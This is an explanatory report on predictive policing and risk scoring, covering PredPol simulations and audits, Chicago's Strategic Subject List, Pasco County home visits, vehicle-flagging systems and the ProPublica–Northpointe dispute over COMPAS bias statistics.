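Inequality between neighbourhoods also grew fastest under PredPol in most scenarios, and slowest under the longer-history map in six of the eight. The racial gap in the share of officers changed fastest under the one-month map in five scenarios. By the last day, the longer-history map was detecting the most crime in six scenarios. A city that ran only a short trial might therefore choose PredPol and later regret it, but the simulation was too short to test this.

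Which neighbourhoods got too many officers depended on the crimes in the data. Semsar and colleagues called a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of crime. With assault records, each method's ten most often over-policed neighbourhoods were all Black except Downtown. With records of all crimes, PredPol mostly over-policed white neighbourhoods such as Mount Vernon and Canton, although its list also included Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill, which are Black. The density maps still over-policed mainly Black neighbourhoods, although they usually shifted towards white ones over time.

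Racial gaps sometimes narrowed during the simulation. In all these cases, patrols were moving towards the group that had less police attention at the start. The researchers expect such gaps to reopen in the other direction once patrols have shifted far enough. That is plausible, but the 300-day simulation was too short to test it.

The comparison between methods is more informative than the size of the effects. An officer on patrol is unlikely to discover half of a neighbourhood's burglaries, so the simulated loop was probably much stronger than a real one. The simulation treated recorded crimes as all crimes, which hides any bias already in Baltimore's records. It also used one reporting rate for the whole city and left out deterrence. Because the location of real crime shifted during 2019, some of the trends may have little to do with patrols.

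### Data or model?

Researchers disagree about whether the data or the forecasting model causes skewed patrols. The Bogotá simulation suggests that the data does, because two different models made much the same errors there. The simulation did not include patrols, so a feedback loop could not have caused those errors.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that PredPol's formula builds in the "near repeat" theory, which holds that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while. If crime does not behave that way, the formula might create false hot spots.

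To test this, they scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so that no square was more dangerous than another. Each crime had a background chance of being recorded, usually about 30%, and this chance rose in squares where the forecast was high, to imitate extra patrols. The loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although crime was still random. A square that happened to have a few more crimes than usual attracted patrols, which produced more records and kept its forecast high.

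The effect depended on the settings. When patrols added few records, the squares did not separate. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every square, which is far more than a real city block would have. With lower numbers based on British police data, the result was inconclusive.

Semsar and colleagues object that only the ten top-ranked areas could receive police, so the hot spots might reflect a shortage of officers rather than a fault in the model. This does not match the method Chapman and colleagues describe, in which the chance of a crime being recorded rose gradually with the forecast across the whole grid. Semsar and colleagues' other objection is stronger. PredPol correctly classed the random crime as background when Chapman and colleagues switched off the extra recording. Only the records differed between the two runs, so the experiment does not show that the formula alone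 creates hot spots.

The urn model supports this objection because it also assigns unequal patrols to identical districts, even though it only counts past incidents and includes no theory of aftershocks. To show that the near-repeat theory is at fault, Chapman and colleagues would have had to run a different kind of forecast on the same grid and find a weaker feedback loop.

The choice of model still matters, because in Baltimore the three methods drifted at different speeds and led to over-policing in different neighbourhoods when given the same crimes. But a police force that replaced PredPol with a plain hot-spot map would still have the feedback loop as long as the map counted incidents discovered by patrols and did not adjust for where those patrols had been.

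## What predictive policing did in practice

Simulations can show how a forecast might skew patrols, but establishing what happened after departments bought the software requires police records. A map that marks Black neighbourhoods more heavily than white ones can do harm only if officers follow it, in which case they may make more arrests there and may or may not prevent crime. The evidence on which areas the maps marked is fairly good, but the evidence on harm and crime prevention is much more limited, mostly because police forces either did not record what officers did with the forecasts or refused to disclose it.

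### Where PredPol's maps pointed

In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo published the first independent analysis of PredPol's real forecasts. A link on the Los Angeles police website had led reporters to cloud storage that the company had left without a password. According to The Markup, they downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 places, including forecasts of oil theft in Venezuela and protests in Bahrain. They kept only predictions for US police agencies with at least six months of data. For 20 of these agencies, they also removed predictions dated outside the period when the agency said it was using the software. That left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies.

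The reporters then worked out which census block group each prediction fell in. A block group usually has 600 to 3,000 residents, and it was the smallest area with recent figures on race and income. Within each jurisdiction, they ranked the block groups by number of predictions and compared the residents of the top and bottom 5% with the population as a whole.

| Number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where the group's share was higher than in the jurisdiction overall | Most-targeted areas | Least-targeted areas |
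|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

If predictions were unrelated to race, each figure would be near 19. The pattern is therefore clearest for white residents and weakest for Latino residents. Targeting also varied with income. Households earning under $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions, and those earning over $200,000 in only 8.

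The link between predictions and residents' race and income was weaker across all block groups than at the extremes. The reporters calculated a rank correlation for each jurisdiction, which would be 1 if ranking areas by number of predictions gave the same order as ranking them by a group's share, and −1 if it gave the reverse order. The median was 0.16 for Black residents, −0.26 for white residents and 0.27 for low-income households. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many prediction boxes covered the parking lots of shopping centres in affluent white areas, and the analysis counted these boxes as targeting the people who lived nearby.

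PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software had no information about who lived where. He said some areas got more boxes because residents there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". This is a serious defence, because the reporters compared predictions with population, not with crime. If burglary is twice as common in a poor neighbourhood, an accurate map will mark it more often, and failing to do so would leave its residents with less protection.

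The Markup answered with federal survey data on who reports crime. White victims of violence are less likely than Black or Latino victims to tell the police. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. That gap would skew the maps slightly towards poorer areas.

Some of the gaps were far larger. In Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for the Buena Vista public housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. Most of this 19-fold gap must come from something else, such as real differences in crime, incidents that officers discovered themselves or the way the formula concentrates its predictions. The Markup's data do not show how much each contributed. Elgin's deputy police chief called the result "bias-by-proxy", and his department has stopped using the software.

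MacDonald also said that the data came from victims. But police and outside experts told the reporters that departments' data feeds included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public. Four agencies were using PredPol to predict drug crime, which the company advised against because officers have so much discretion in drug enforcement. The police chief of Piscataway, New Jersey, one of the four, did not recall that advice. PredPol's main answer to worries about feedback loops was therefore true of the product when used as the company recommended, but not of how some customers used it.

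### Did the maps change what officers did?

Reporters filed more than 100 requests for police records, and 11 agencies supplied usable data on more than 270,000 arrests. In all 11, the areas PredPol targeted most had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. However, the arrest rate in those areas was the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day.

The maps seem to have marked places where police were already making arrests, without changing the number of arrests. The evidence is weak because the reporters could not tell why an officer was at a given address. Officers might also have stopped more people without arresting them. Still, when The Markup later asked the other agencies whether any arrest had come directly from a prediction, none could name one.

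A case from Elgin shows how hard it is to trace harm to PredPol. In 2020 an officer arrested Jonathan King for trespassing and weapons possession at Buena Vista, a complex that had banned him years earlier. His partner, Brianna Hernandez, lived there with their three children, and she said the arrest led to a notice that the landlord intended to evict her. The arrest took place during a period for which the software had predicted crime, but the deputy chief said officers were there because of police programmes focused on the complex. Heavy policing had consequences for this family, whether or not PredPol contributed to it.

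Two 2019 studies of policing, neither about predictive software, suggest what harm could result if officers did follow such maps. In one, cited by The Markup, a surge of hot-spot policing in New York lowered the school performance of Black boys from the affected neighbourhoods. In the other, the more often police stopped boys, the more delinquent behaviour the boys reported up to 18 months later.

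### Plainfield, where officers ignored the map

PredPol's accuracy is hard to measure because the company says that patrols deter crime. If officers visit a box where crime was forecast and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the visit may have worked. The forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, can be checked without this problem. The city paid $20,500 for its first year's subscription, but officials said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols.

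The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared Plainfield's forecasts from late February to mid-December 2018 with recorded crimes. The reporters left out 129 forecasts for boxes that an officer had happened to visit. They counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the box during the predicted shift, which lasted a little over 11 hours. To allow for errors in addresses, they enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet across.

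| Type of crime | Forecasts | Correct forecasts | Crimes on record | Crimes that a forecast matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup's news story accompanying the analysis, emphasised that the software was right less than 1% of the time. The figure is low partly because PredPol made 80 forecasts a day for a city that recorded about one crime of these types a day. Even if every crime had matched a different forecast, only 336 of the 23,760 forecasts, or 1.4%, would have been right.

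A fairer test is the share of crimes the software predicted, compared with chance. The reporters thought it did slightly better than chance, but a rough calculation suggests it did better than that, at least for robbery and assault. About nine boxes for these crimes were active at any one time, covering about 2% of Plainfield's six square miles. Boxes placed at random would have matched about 2% of robberies and assaults, and PredPol's matched 14%. For burglary, the boxes covered about 3.4% of the city and matched 7% of the crimes, but with only eight matches the difference could be luck.

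Predicting crime better than chance is easy because crime is so concentrated. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks, and anyone who knows which blocks those are can do much better than chance. In a 2019 thesis, Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote that officers had told her they could make similar predictions from experience. The Markup did not compare PredPol with a simple hot-spot map, so its analysis does not show whether the software improved on one.

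Acting on the forecasts would also have taken a lot of officers' time. Officers would have had to cover about 286 robbery and assault boxes, each for a whole shift, for every such crime that happened while they were there. The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson objected to these long windows, since the software was supposed to tell officers when to be somewhere as well as where. Plainfield may have been an unusually hard case. When Elgin complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

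### The Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles trials compared PredPol with human crime analysts. In three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, a computer randomly chose each day whether officers would get a map from the algorithm or from the division's analyst. Both maps had 20 boxes of the same size, and officers did not know which kind they had. Because the choice was random, any consistent difference between the two sets of days should come from the maps.

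Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used the trial to look for racial bias. Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol. They compared arrests of Black, Latino and white people on the two kinds of day, after adjusting North Hollywood's figures because it had fewer algorithm days:

| Division | All arrests, analyst days | All arrests, algorithm days | Arrests inside boxes, analyst days | Arrests inside boxes, algorithm days |
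|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 | 1,092 | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 | 1,531 | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 2,840 | 2,702 | 102 | 208 |

In each division as a whole, the algorithm made no significant difference to the number of arrests or their racial make-up. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 66% of arrests across the division on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days.

Arrests roughly doubled inside the boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. They found that arrests per reported crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in Foothill. The doubling still matters to people who live in the boxes, since the maps may have moved arrests to their blocks from elsewhere in the division.

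The racial make-up of arrests inside the boxes did not change significantly either. The Black share went from 6% to 15% in Foothill, stayed at 26% in North Hollywood and went from 70% to 76% in Southwest. With only 169 arrests in the analysts' boxes, these changes could easily be due to chance, but the trial could also have missed a moderate racial effect.

Even a larger trial would not have shown whether the patrols were biased, because it would have compared two maps that were both based on police records. If those records overstated crime in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the analyst and the algorithm could both have sent officers there too often, and the trial would have found no difference. Brantingham and colleagues conclude only that the algorithm did not make the pattern worse, and they acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether the arrests themselves were biased.

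The trial also counted only arrests, which make up about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public (about 24,000 of about 1.5 million in an average year). Officers could have stopped and searched many more people in the boxes without affecting the arrest figures. Brantingham and colleagues think this is unlikely, because arrests would normally rise along with stops, but they had no data on stops to check.

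In another 2018 study, PredPol's founders and their co-authors calculated that its software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. MacDonald said the company did not send the study to police departments because it was independent academic work.

### Did the patrols reduce crime?

The best evidence that PredPol prevented crime also comes from Los Angeles. Mohler and colleagues found that the algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes. They estimated that an average amount of patrol time reduced crime by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps. The estimate for the analysts' maps was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

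Those figures don't show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. As Brantingham and colleagues point out, the margins of error were wide enough for the two effects to be equal. Another problem is that the researchers estimated the effects by relating crime to the time officers spent in the boxes, and only the maps were assigned at random. Officers went to the boxes when they had time between calls. They would have had more time on quiet days, so longer patrols could coincide with less crime even if they prevented none.

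In a separate experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, property crime fell no further where police used a statistical model to pick high-risk blocks than where they used ordinary hot-spot maps. The experiment was small, and some districts did not carry out the programme as planned, so it could have missed a real effect.

Hot-spot policing itself has a much better record, but nobody seems to have shown in a trial large enough to be convincing that an algorithm improves on it.

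### Chicago's list

Chicago's Strategic Subject List began as a pilot in 2013, when the police department sent its district commanders the names of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model based its ratings mainly on whom each person had been arrested with. The commanders decided for themselves what to do with the names.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). Because the 426 listed people were not chosen at random, the researchers matched them with unlisted people who had looked about equally likely to be listed. Listed people were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The pilot also did not affect the city's homicide trend.

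Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, the department introduced the list to protect people but used it partly to arrest them. The evaluation also can't rule out that listed people were more involved in violence than their matches in ways the data did not capture, but this difference would not explain why the list failed to protect anyone.

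The list might also have failed because homicide is rare, even if the ranking was good. Saunders and colleagues note that someone at "very high risk" of homicide may have a 1% chance of it in a year. At that rate, a programme that worked perfectly for 100 such people would prevent about one homicide a year.

The list grew enormously after the pilot. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The department scored everyone whom it had arrested at least once in the previous four years, even for a minor offence. The score was meant to predict whether a person would shoot someone or be shot within 18 months. By the fifth version, its inputs were:

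- age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher;
- times the person had been shot, or had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault;
- arrests for violence, illegal weapons and drugs;
- gang affiliation;
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling.

The tool was supposed to identify likely victims, but it gave no score to people the police had never arrested, even if they had been shot, because the department's system assigned identifying numbers only to people the police had arrested. It therefore left out many likely victims.

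Upturn (2017), a group that studies technology and civil rights, analysed the city's published version of the list and counted 127,513 people who had never been arrested or shot, about 90,000 of whom had high-risk scores. This seems to conflict with the inspector general's account that only people who had been arrested got scores. Probably the published file listed only certain kinds of arrest, and these people had been arrested for something less serious.

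The inspector general's other findings were mostly about neglect:

- The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Someone who stayed out of trouble for those two and a half years kept the old score.
- Some records had no age at latest arrest, and others showed people committing crimes after they had died. These errors affected only a small percentage of people.
- The scores treated an arrest as proof of guilt, even if prosecutors dropped the charge or a court acquitted the person.
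- The only training material for commanders still described the third version of the model.

As a result, commanders misunderstood the list. One thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer thought all of them were. In the department's data, the figure was 16.3%.

Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and in March 2015 officers began writing them into arrest reports, where other agencies could see them. The department also shared scores with the county sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors, although senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. Police used the scores to help decide who got a "custom notification", in which they offered social services. Someone who had received a notification could face harsher charges if arrested again, even if no earlier arrest had led to a conviction.

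The racial pattern on the list followed from how the department made it. The Chicago Sun-Times reported in 2017 that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men. According to the inspector general, the demographic breakdown of everyone with a score mirrored that of arrests in the city. Neither figure shows whether the model overstated Black men's risk. Answering that would require comparing people of different races who had the same score. RAND evaluated the first version, but the department was using the fifth by the time the report came out, and it did not have versions two to five evaluated.

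Chicago shut down the programme on 1 November 2019. The $3.8 million in federal grants for it had run out, and the police department had no plan to continue without them. The department had not obtained the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, whose researchers calculated the scores.

### Home visits in Pasco County

The clearest documented harm from person-based prediction was in Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office made a list of people it expected to commit crimes and sent deputies to check on them at home. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that deputies had made more than 12,500 of these visits. At least one in ten people on the list were minors, many of whom had only one or two earlier arrests.

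In 2021 the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, sued the sheriff on behalf of four residents. In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled the case without a trial, admitted that it had violated the residents' constitutional rights and paid $105,000. It had already ended the programme.

The harm came from deputies repeatedly visiting people on the list whom nobody suspected of a particular crime. These visits would have raised the same legal problem if a sergeant had picked the names. The scoring mattered because it kept producing names, and because a prediction gave deputies a reason to return to a teenager's home when there was no new offence to investigate.

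### Britain

The British evidence is mostly about which forces have the tools. Amnesty's 2025 count of 33 forces relied heavily on police responses to freedom-of-information requests. The count shows that prediction had become routine, but it includes everything from basic hot-spot mapping to scoring individuals. It can't show how many people the tools affected, or whether forces would have patrolled differently without them. Amnesty's argument that the tools are racist rests mainly on the data they use, since police in Britain are much more likely to stop and search Black people than white people. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect police to concentrate officers where people report the most crime. Nobody has published a British equivalent of the PredPol analysis that could test either position.

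The Ministry of Justice has also tried to predict who will kill. The civil liberties group Statewatch revealed the work in April 2025 from documents it had obtained. The ministry first called it the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed it. Officials said it was only research into whether data on convicted offenders could improve existing assessments of people on probation. Statewatch said the documents also referred to data about people without convictions, including victims, but the ministry denied this. A research model does not affect anyone's treatment until officials act on its results, but the project shows that the government was interested in predicting what individuals would do as well as mapping crime.

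In August 2025 the government announced a national crime map for England and Wales that would use AI to forecast where crime was likely, combining data from police, councils and social services. Ministers committed an initial £4 million, with prototypes due by April 2026 and a working system by 2030. Police forces are also preparing to share far more of their intelligence with one another, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). They are developing tools with the American company Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyse sensitive data, including the contents of mobile phones. These tools are mainly for investigation, but larger shared databases would also make predictive tools easier to build.

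### What is running in the United States in late 2026

PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which also sells gunshot detectors, hired PredPol's engineers and moved its customers to a product called Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of PredPol's prediction code. It did not need the code because it had already bought a rival product, HunchLab, in 2018. Police departments can therefore still buy patrol forecasts, but SoundThinking sells them as part of a larger system for managing patrols.

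Much of the recent growth in predictive policing is in tools that pick out vehicles. Automated licence plate readers photograph passing cars and record the time and place. Police have long used them to look for stolen cars and known suspects. Newer software searches the records for travel patterns that look suspicious, which can direct police attention to drivers nobody had suspected.

The US Border Patrol runs the best-documented system of this kind. Tau and Burke (2025) described it in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, an Associated Press report based on court records, police documents and interviews with eight former officials. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. A short trip to the border region and back can be enough to get a vehicle flagged. Agents may then ask local police to find a reason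 to stop the car, such as speeding or tinted windows, without mentioning the tip.

In 2022, for example, Texas deputies stopped Alek Schott of Houston after he had spent a night in a town about 80 miles from the border. They searched his car, found nothing and let him go after more than an hour. The deputy who made the stop said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". In 2025 police stopped a driver for a small trucking company and arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, but the company's owner estimated that he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

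Accounts differ on how often the flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he had found contraband 85% of the time once he learned to recognise the patterns. A former official from another region knew of no successful stop based on travel patterns alone. A hypothetical example makes the deputy's figure easier to believe. If 100 of 10,000 drivers on a road were carrying contraband, and the system flagged 80 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 others, it would flag 575 drivers, of whom 495 (86%) would be innocent.

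The system has continued to expand. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) reported that residents of Southern California were noticing new plate readers that appeared to belong to the Border Patrol. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed that the units that examine financial activity are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. In one case, described in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, an analyst saw what he considered signs of drug dealing in Kyle Olson's finances and alerted the Montana Highway Patrol. An officer stopped Olson in May, citing an obstructed licence plate, and police found marijuana in the car. Prosecutors charged him with intending to distribute it.

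Local police can get similar tools from private companies. In October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a report on Flock Safety, which has about 120,000 cameras across the country. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* that Flock has advertised a feature that alerts police when suspect vehicles turn up in several states. One woman told the ACLU that an officer stopped her on a road trip and said a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". Flock says its technology supported more than a million investigations and incidents in 2025. That total includes ordinary searches for known vehicles, so it is weak evidence of how well the pattern alerts work.

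Nobody outside these agencies can measure racial bias in the vehicle flags the way The Markup measured it in PredPol's maps. That would require a list of the drivers the software flagged, each driver's race, and what officers found when they stopped them. The Border Patrol's parent agency says it operates under strict policies and federal law, but it does not discuss its targeting criteria. Stops like Schott's leave even less evidence than PredPol's boxes did, because the officer records a traffic violation as the reason for the stop.

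## COMPAS: the Broward County evidence and the dispute over it

Researchers know much more about COMPAS's mistakes than about those of the Border Patrol's vehicle flags, because journalists published the scores and later arrests of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida. Critics and defenders of COMPAS have mostly argued from this one dataset.

### How COMPAS produces a score

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Staff fill in a questionnaire of up to 137 items, partly from official records and partly from the defendant's answers. None of the items is about race, but one is about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. The software then calculates separate scores for the risk of reoffending, reoffending violently and missing court.

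Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, has published the general form of its formulas. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, quote the one for violent reoffending, which amounts to

raw score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × problems with work and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance.

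The score for general reoffending uses criminal involvement and drug or alcohol problems as inputs instead of violence and noncompliance. The company keeps secret the weights (*w*) and how it combines answers into inputs such as "history of violence".

Critics often give the number of inputs as 137. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant insisted that the risk score has only six, and that the vast majority of the 137 items measure needs. The counts differ partly because several inputs are themselves small scales. According to Rudin and colleagues' list, each of the two reoffending scores uses two ages and three scales, which draw on 26 questionnaire items between them.

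The software converts the raw score into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference population. COMPAS labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A score of 8 is therefore a rank and does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. *Predicting Crime*, a course chapter from Elements of Data Science on the Broward data, shows that 20% of 7,214 defendants scored 1 and only 5% scored 10, so the reference population was probably riskier than the people Broward was scoring.

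Officials use COMPAS results for many purposes. In *Risk/Needs Assessments*, equivant argues that such tools are as much for identifying what help offenders need as for assessing risk. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, has adopted COMPAS, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study, lists housing, security and programmes among the decisions that accurate ratings can inform. Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin judges saw COMPAS scores at sentencing, which led to the Loomis case.

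### ProPublica's study

The 2016 story by Angwin and colleagues began with two arrests. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, helped take a child's bicycle and scooter, and dropped them when a woman ran after her. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

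ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters also tested the scores on thousands of people, since two cases can't show a pattern. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them to about 80,000 criminal records. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

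The reporters' outcome measure was a new arrest within two years, a period they took from Northpointe's guide. They left out traffic tickets, some municipal offences and arrests for missing a court date. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people who either had a new arrest within two years or had spent at least two years outside jail and prison. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores.

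| | Black, rated low | Black, rated medium or high | White, rated low | White, rated medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48% of the white defendants with a new arrest as low risk (461 of 966), compared with 28% of the Black defendants with a new arrest (532 of 1,901).

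The story also described COMPAS as only somewhat more accurate than a coin flip, because 61% of the people it rated higher risk had a new arrest. This comparison understates the tool's performance, since about 45% of a group chosen by coin flip would have had a new arrest, the same rate as among all 7,214 people. Among those COMPAS rated low risk, 31% had a new arrest.

Of the people the violence score rated higher risk, 20% had a new arrest for violence, compared with 8% of those it rated low. The 20% figure makes the score look worse than the one for general reoffending, but arrests for violence were rare. False positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, a gap similar to the one for general reoffending.

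To test whether Black defendants got higher scores because they were younger or had longer records, the reporters used a logistic regression on 6,172 people to estimate the odds of a medium or high score. The model included race, sex, age band, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later arrested again. They reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely for violence.

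The published 45% applies to one kind of defendant. In the regression, being Black multiplies the odds of a higher score by *e*^0.477 = 1.61. A white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no earlier offences and no later arrest has a 17.9% chance of a higher score. A Black man with the same details has a 25.9% chance, which is 45% higher. If both men have five earlier offences, the white man's chance is 45% and the Black man's is 57%, which is only 26% higher. The regression shows a racial gap in both cases, but the published percentage overstates its relative size for people with long records.

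The study also found that COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's. Among people rated high risk, about 48% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men. Northpointe sold a version designed for women, but Broward did not use it.

### The replies from Northpointe and from Flores and colleagues

In 2016, Northpointe published a 37-page rebuttal by its researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. The company, later renamed equivant, summarized it in *Response to ProPublica*, which attributes the finding of racial bias to statistical errors, including badly specified regressions and misuse of the tool's error rates.

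In its rebuttal, Northpointe mainly argued that a judge sees the score but does not know who will reoffend, so the relevant measure is how often people with a given rating are later rearrested. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, according to the counts in the table. Northpointe called this similarity predictive parity. It also claimed "accuracy equity", meaning that the AUC was similar for both races. It described the unequal false positive rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

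Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in September 2016. Lowenkamp had also co-written the study defending criminal history in federal risk scores. The three said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They feared that a faulty study would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment, and they thought risk scores might be less biased than the decisions they were meant to inform.

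They reanalysed 5,278 Black and white defendants from the reporters' data, using a test for bias common in educational testing. It asks whether the same score goes with the same outcome in each group. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, and rearrest rates were similar within each category:

| Rating for general reoffending | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
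|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

In a regression with age, sex and COMPAS score, race did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. The violence scale fitted Black and white defendants less evenly. Among people rated high risk for violence, 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants had a new violent arrest. Black defendants also had the higher rate in the other two risk categories, although race was again not significant after controlling for age, sex and score.

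Flores and colleagues also objected to combining medium and high scores, and said that researchers should try both ways of dividing three categories into two:

| What counts as "higher risk" | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False negative rate, Black | False negative rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high | 42% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| High only | 14% | 5% | 62% | 80% |

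The disparity persists at the stricter cut-off. The gap in false positive rates falls from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rises from about two to nearly three. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites the higher ratio as evidence that the disparity is starker at the higher cut-off. Someone concerned with how many people are wrongly rated high could fairly reply that it is smaller.

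The objection to the sample was that Northpointe had developed the reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, while the reporters studied only people awaiting trial. This is a good reason not to generalise from Broward to probation offices. But the county used the scores on people awaiting trial, so the reporters tested COMPAS on the people it affected there. Flores and colleagues explicitly declined to judge the county's use of the scores.

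Their criticism of another of ProPublica's tests was stronger. ProPublica had found that white defendants rated high risk reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants rated low risk, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants, and concluded that the score worked differently by race. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though the sample included more than 10,000 people and even small differences usually pass that threshold in a sample so large.

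### ProPublica's answer

The reporters answered that defendants have different interests from judges. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating, a disparity that can exist even if the rating is equally reliable for both races.

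They also argued that COMPAS rated too many Black defendants and too few white defendants as higher risk. Among Black defendants, it rated 59% as higher risk, and 51% had a new arrest. Among white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. This comparison makes sense only if a medium score is a prediction that the person will reoffend, and Northpointe never said it was.

One of the reporters' technical arguments was wrong. They calculated that a higher-risk rating multiplied a white defendant's odds of a new arrest by 2.23 and a Black defendant's by 1.61. In their technical response, they took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black one. The rating was more informative for white defendants, but they started from lower odds, so those with a higher score were still slightly less likely to have a new arrest. Without regard to scores, the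 odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. For Black defendants with a higher score, 1.06 × 1.61 gives odds of about 1.7, a 63% chance of a new arrest. For white defendants, 0.65 × 2.23 gives 1.45, a 59% chance.

The reporters conceded that four of the 10,985 people in one analysis had overlapping time records but said that removing them would not change the results.

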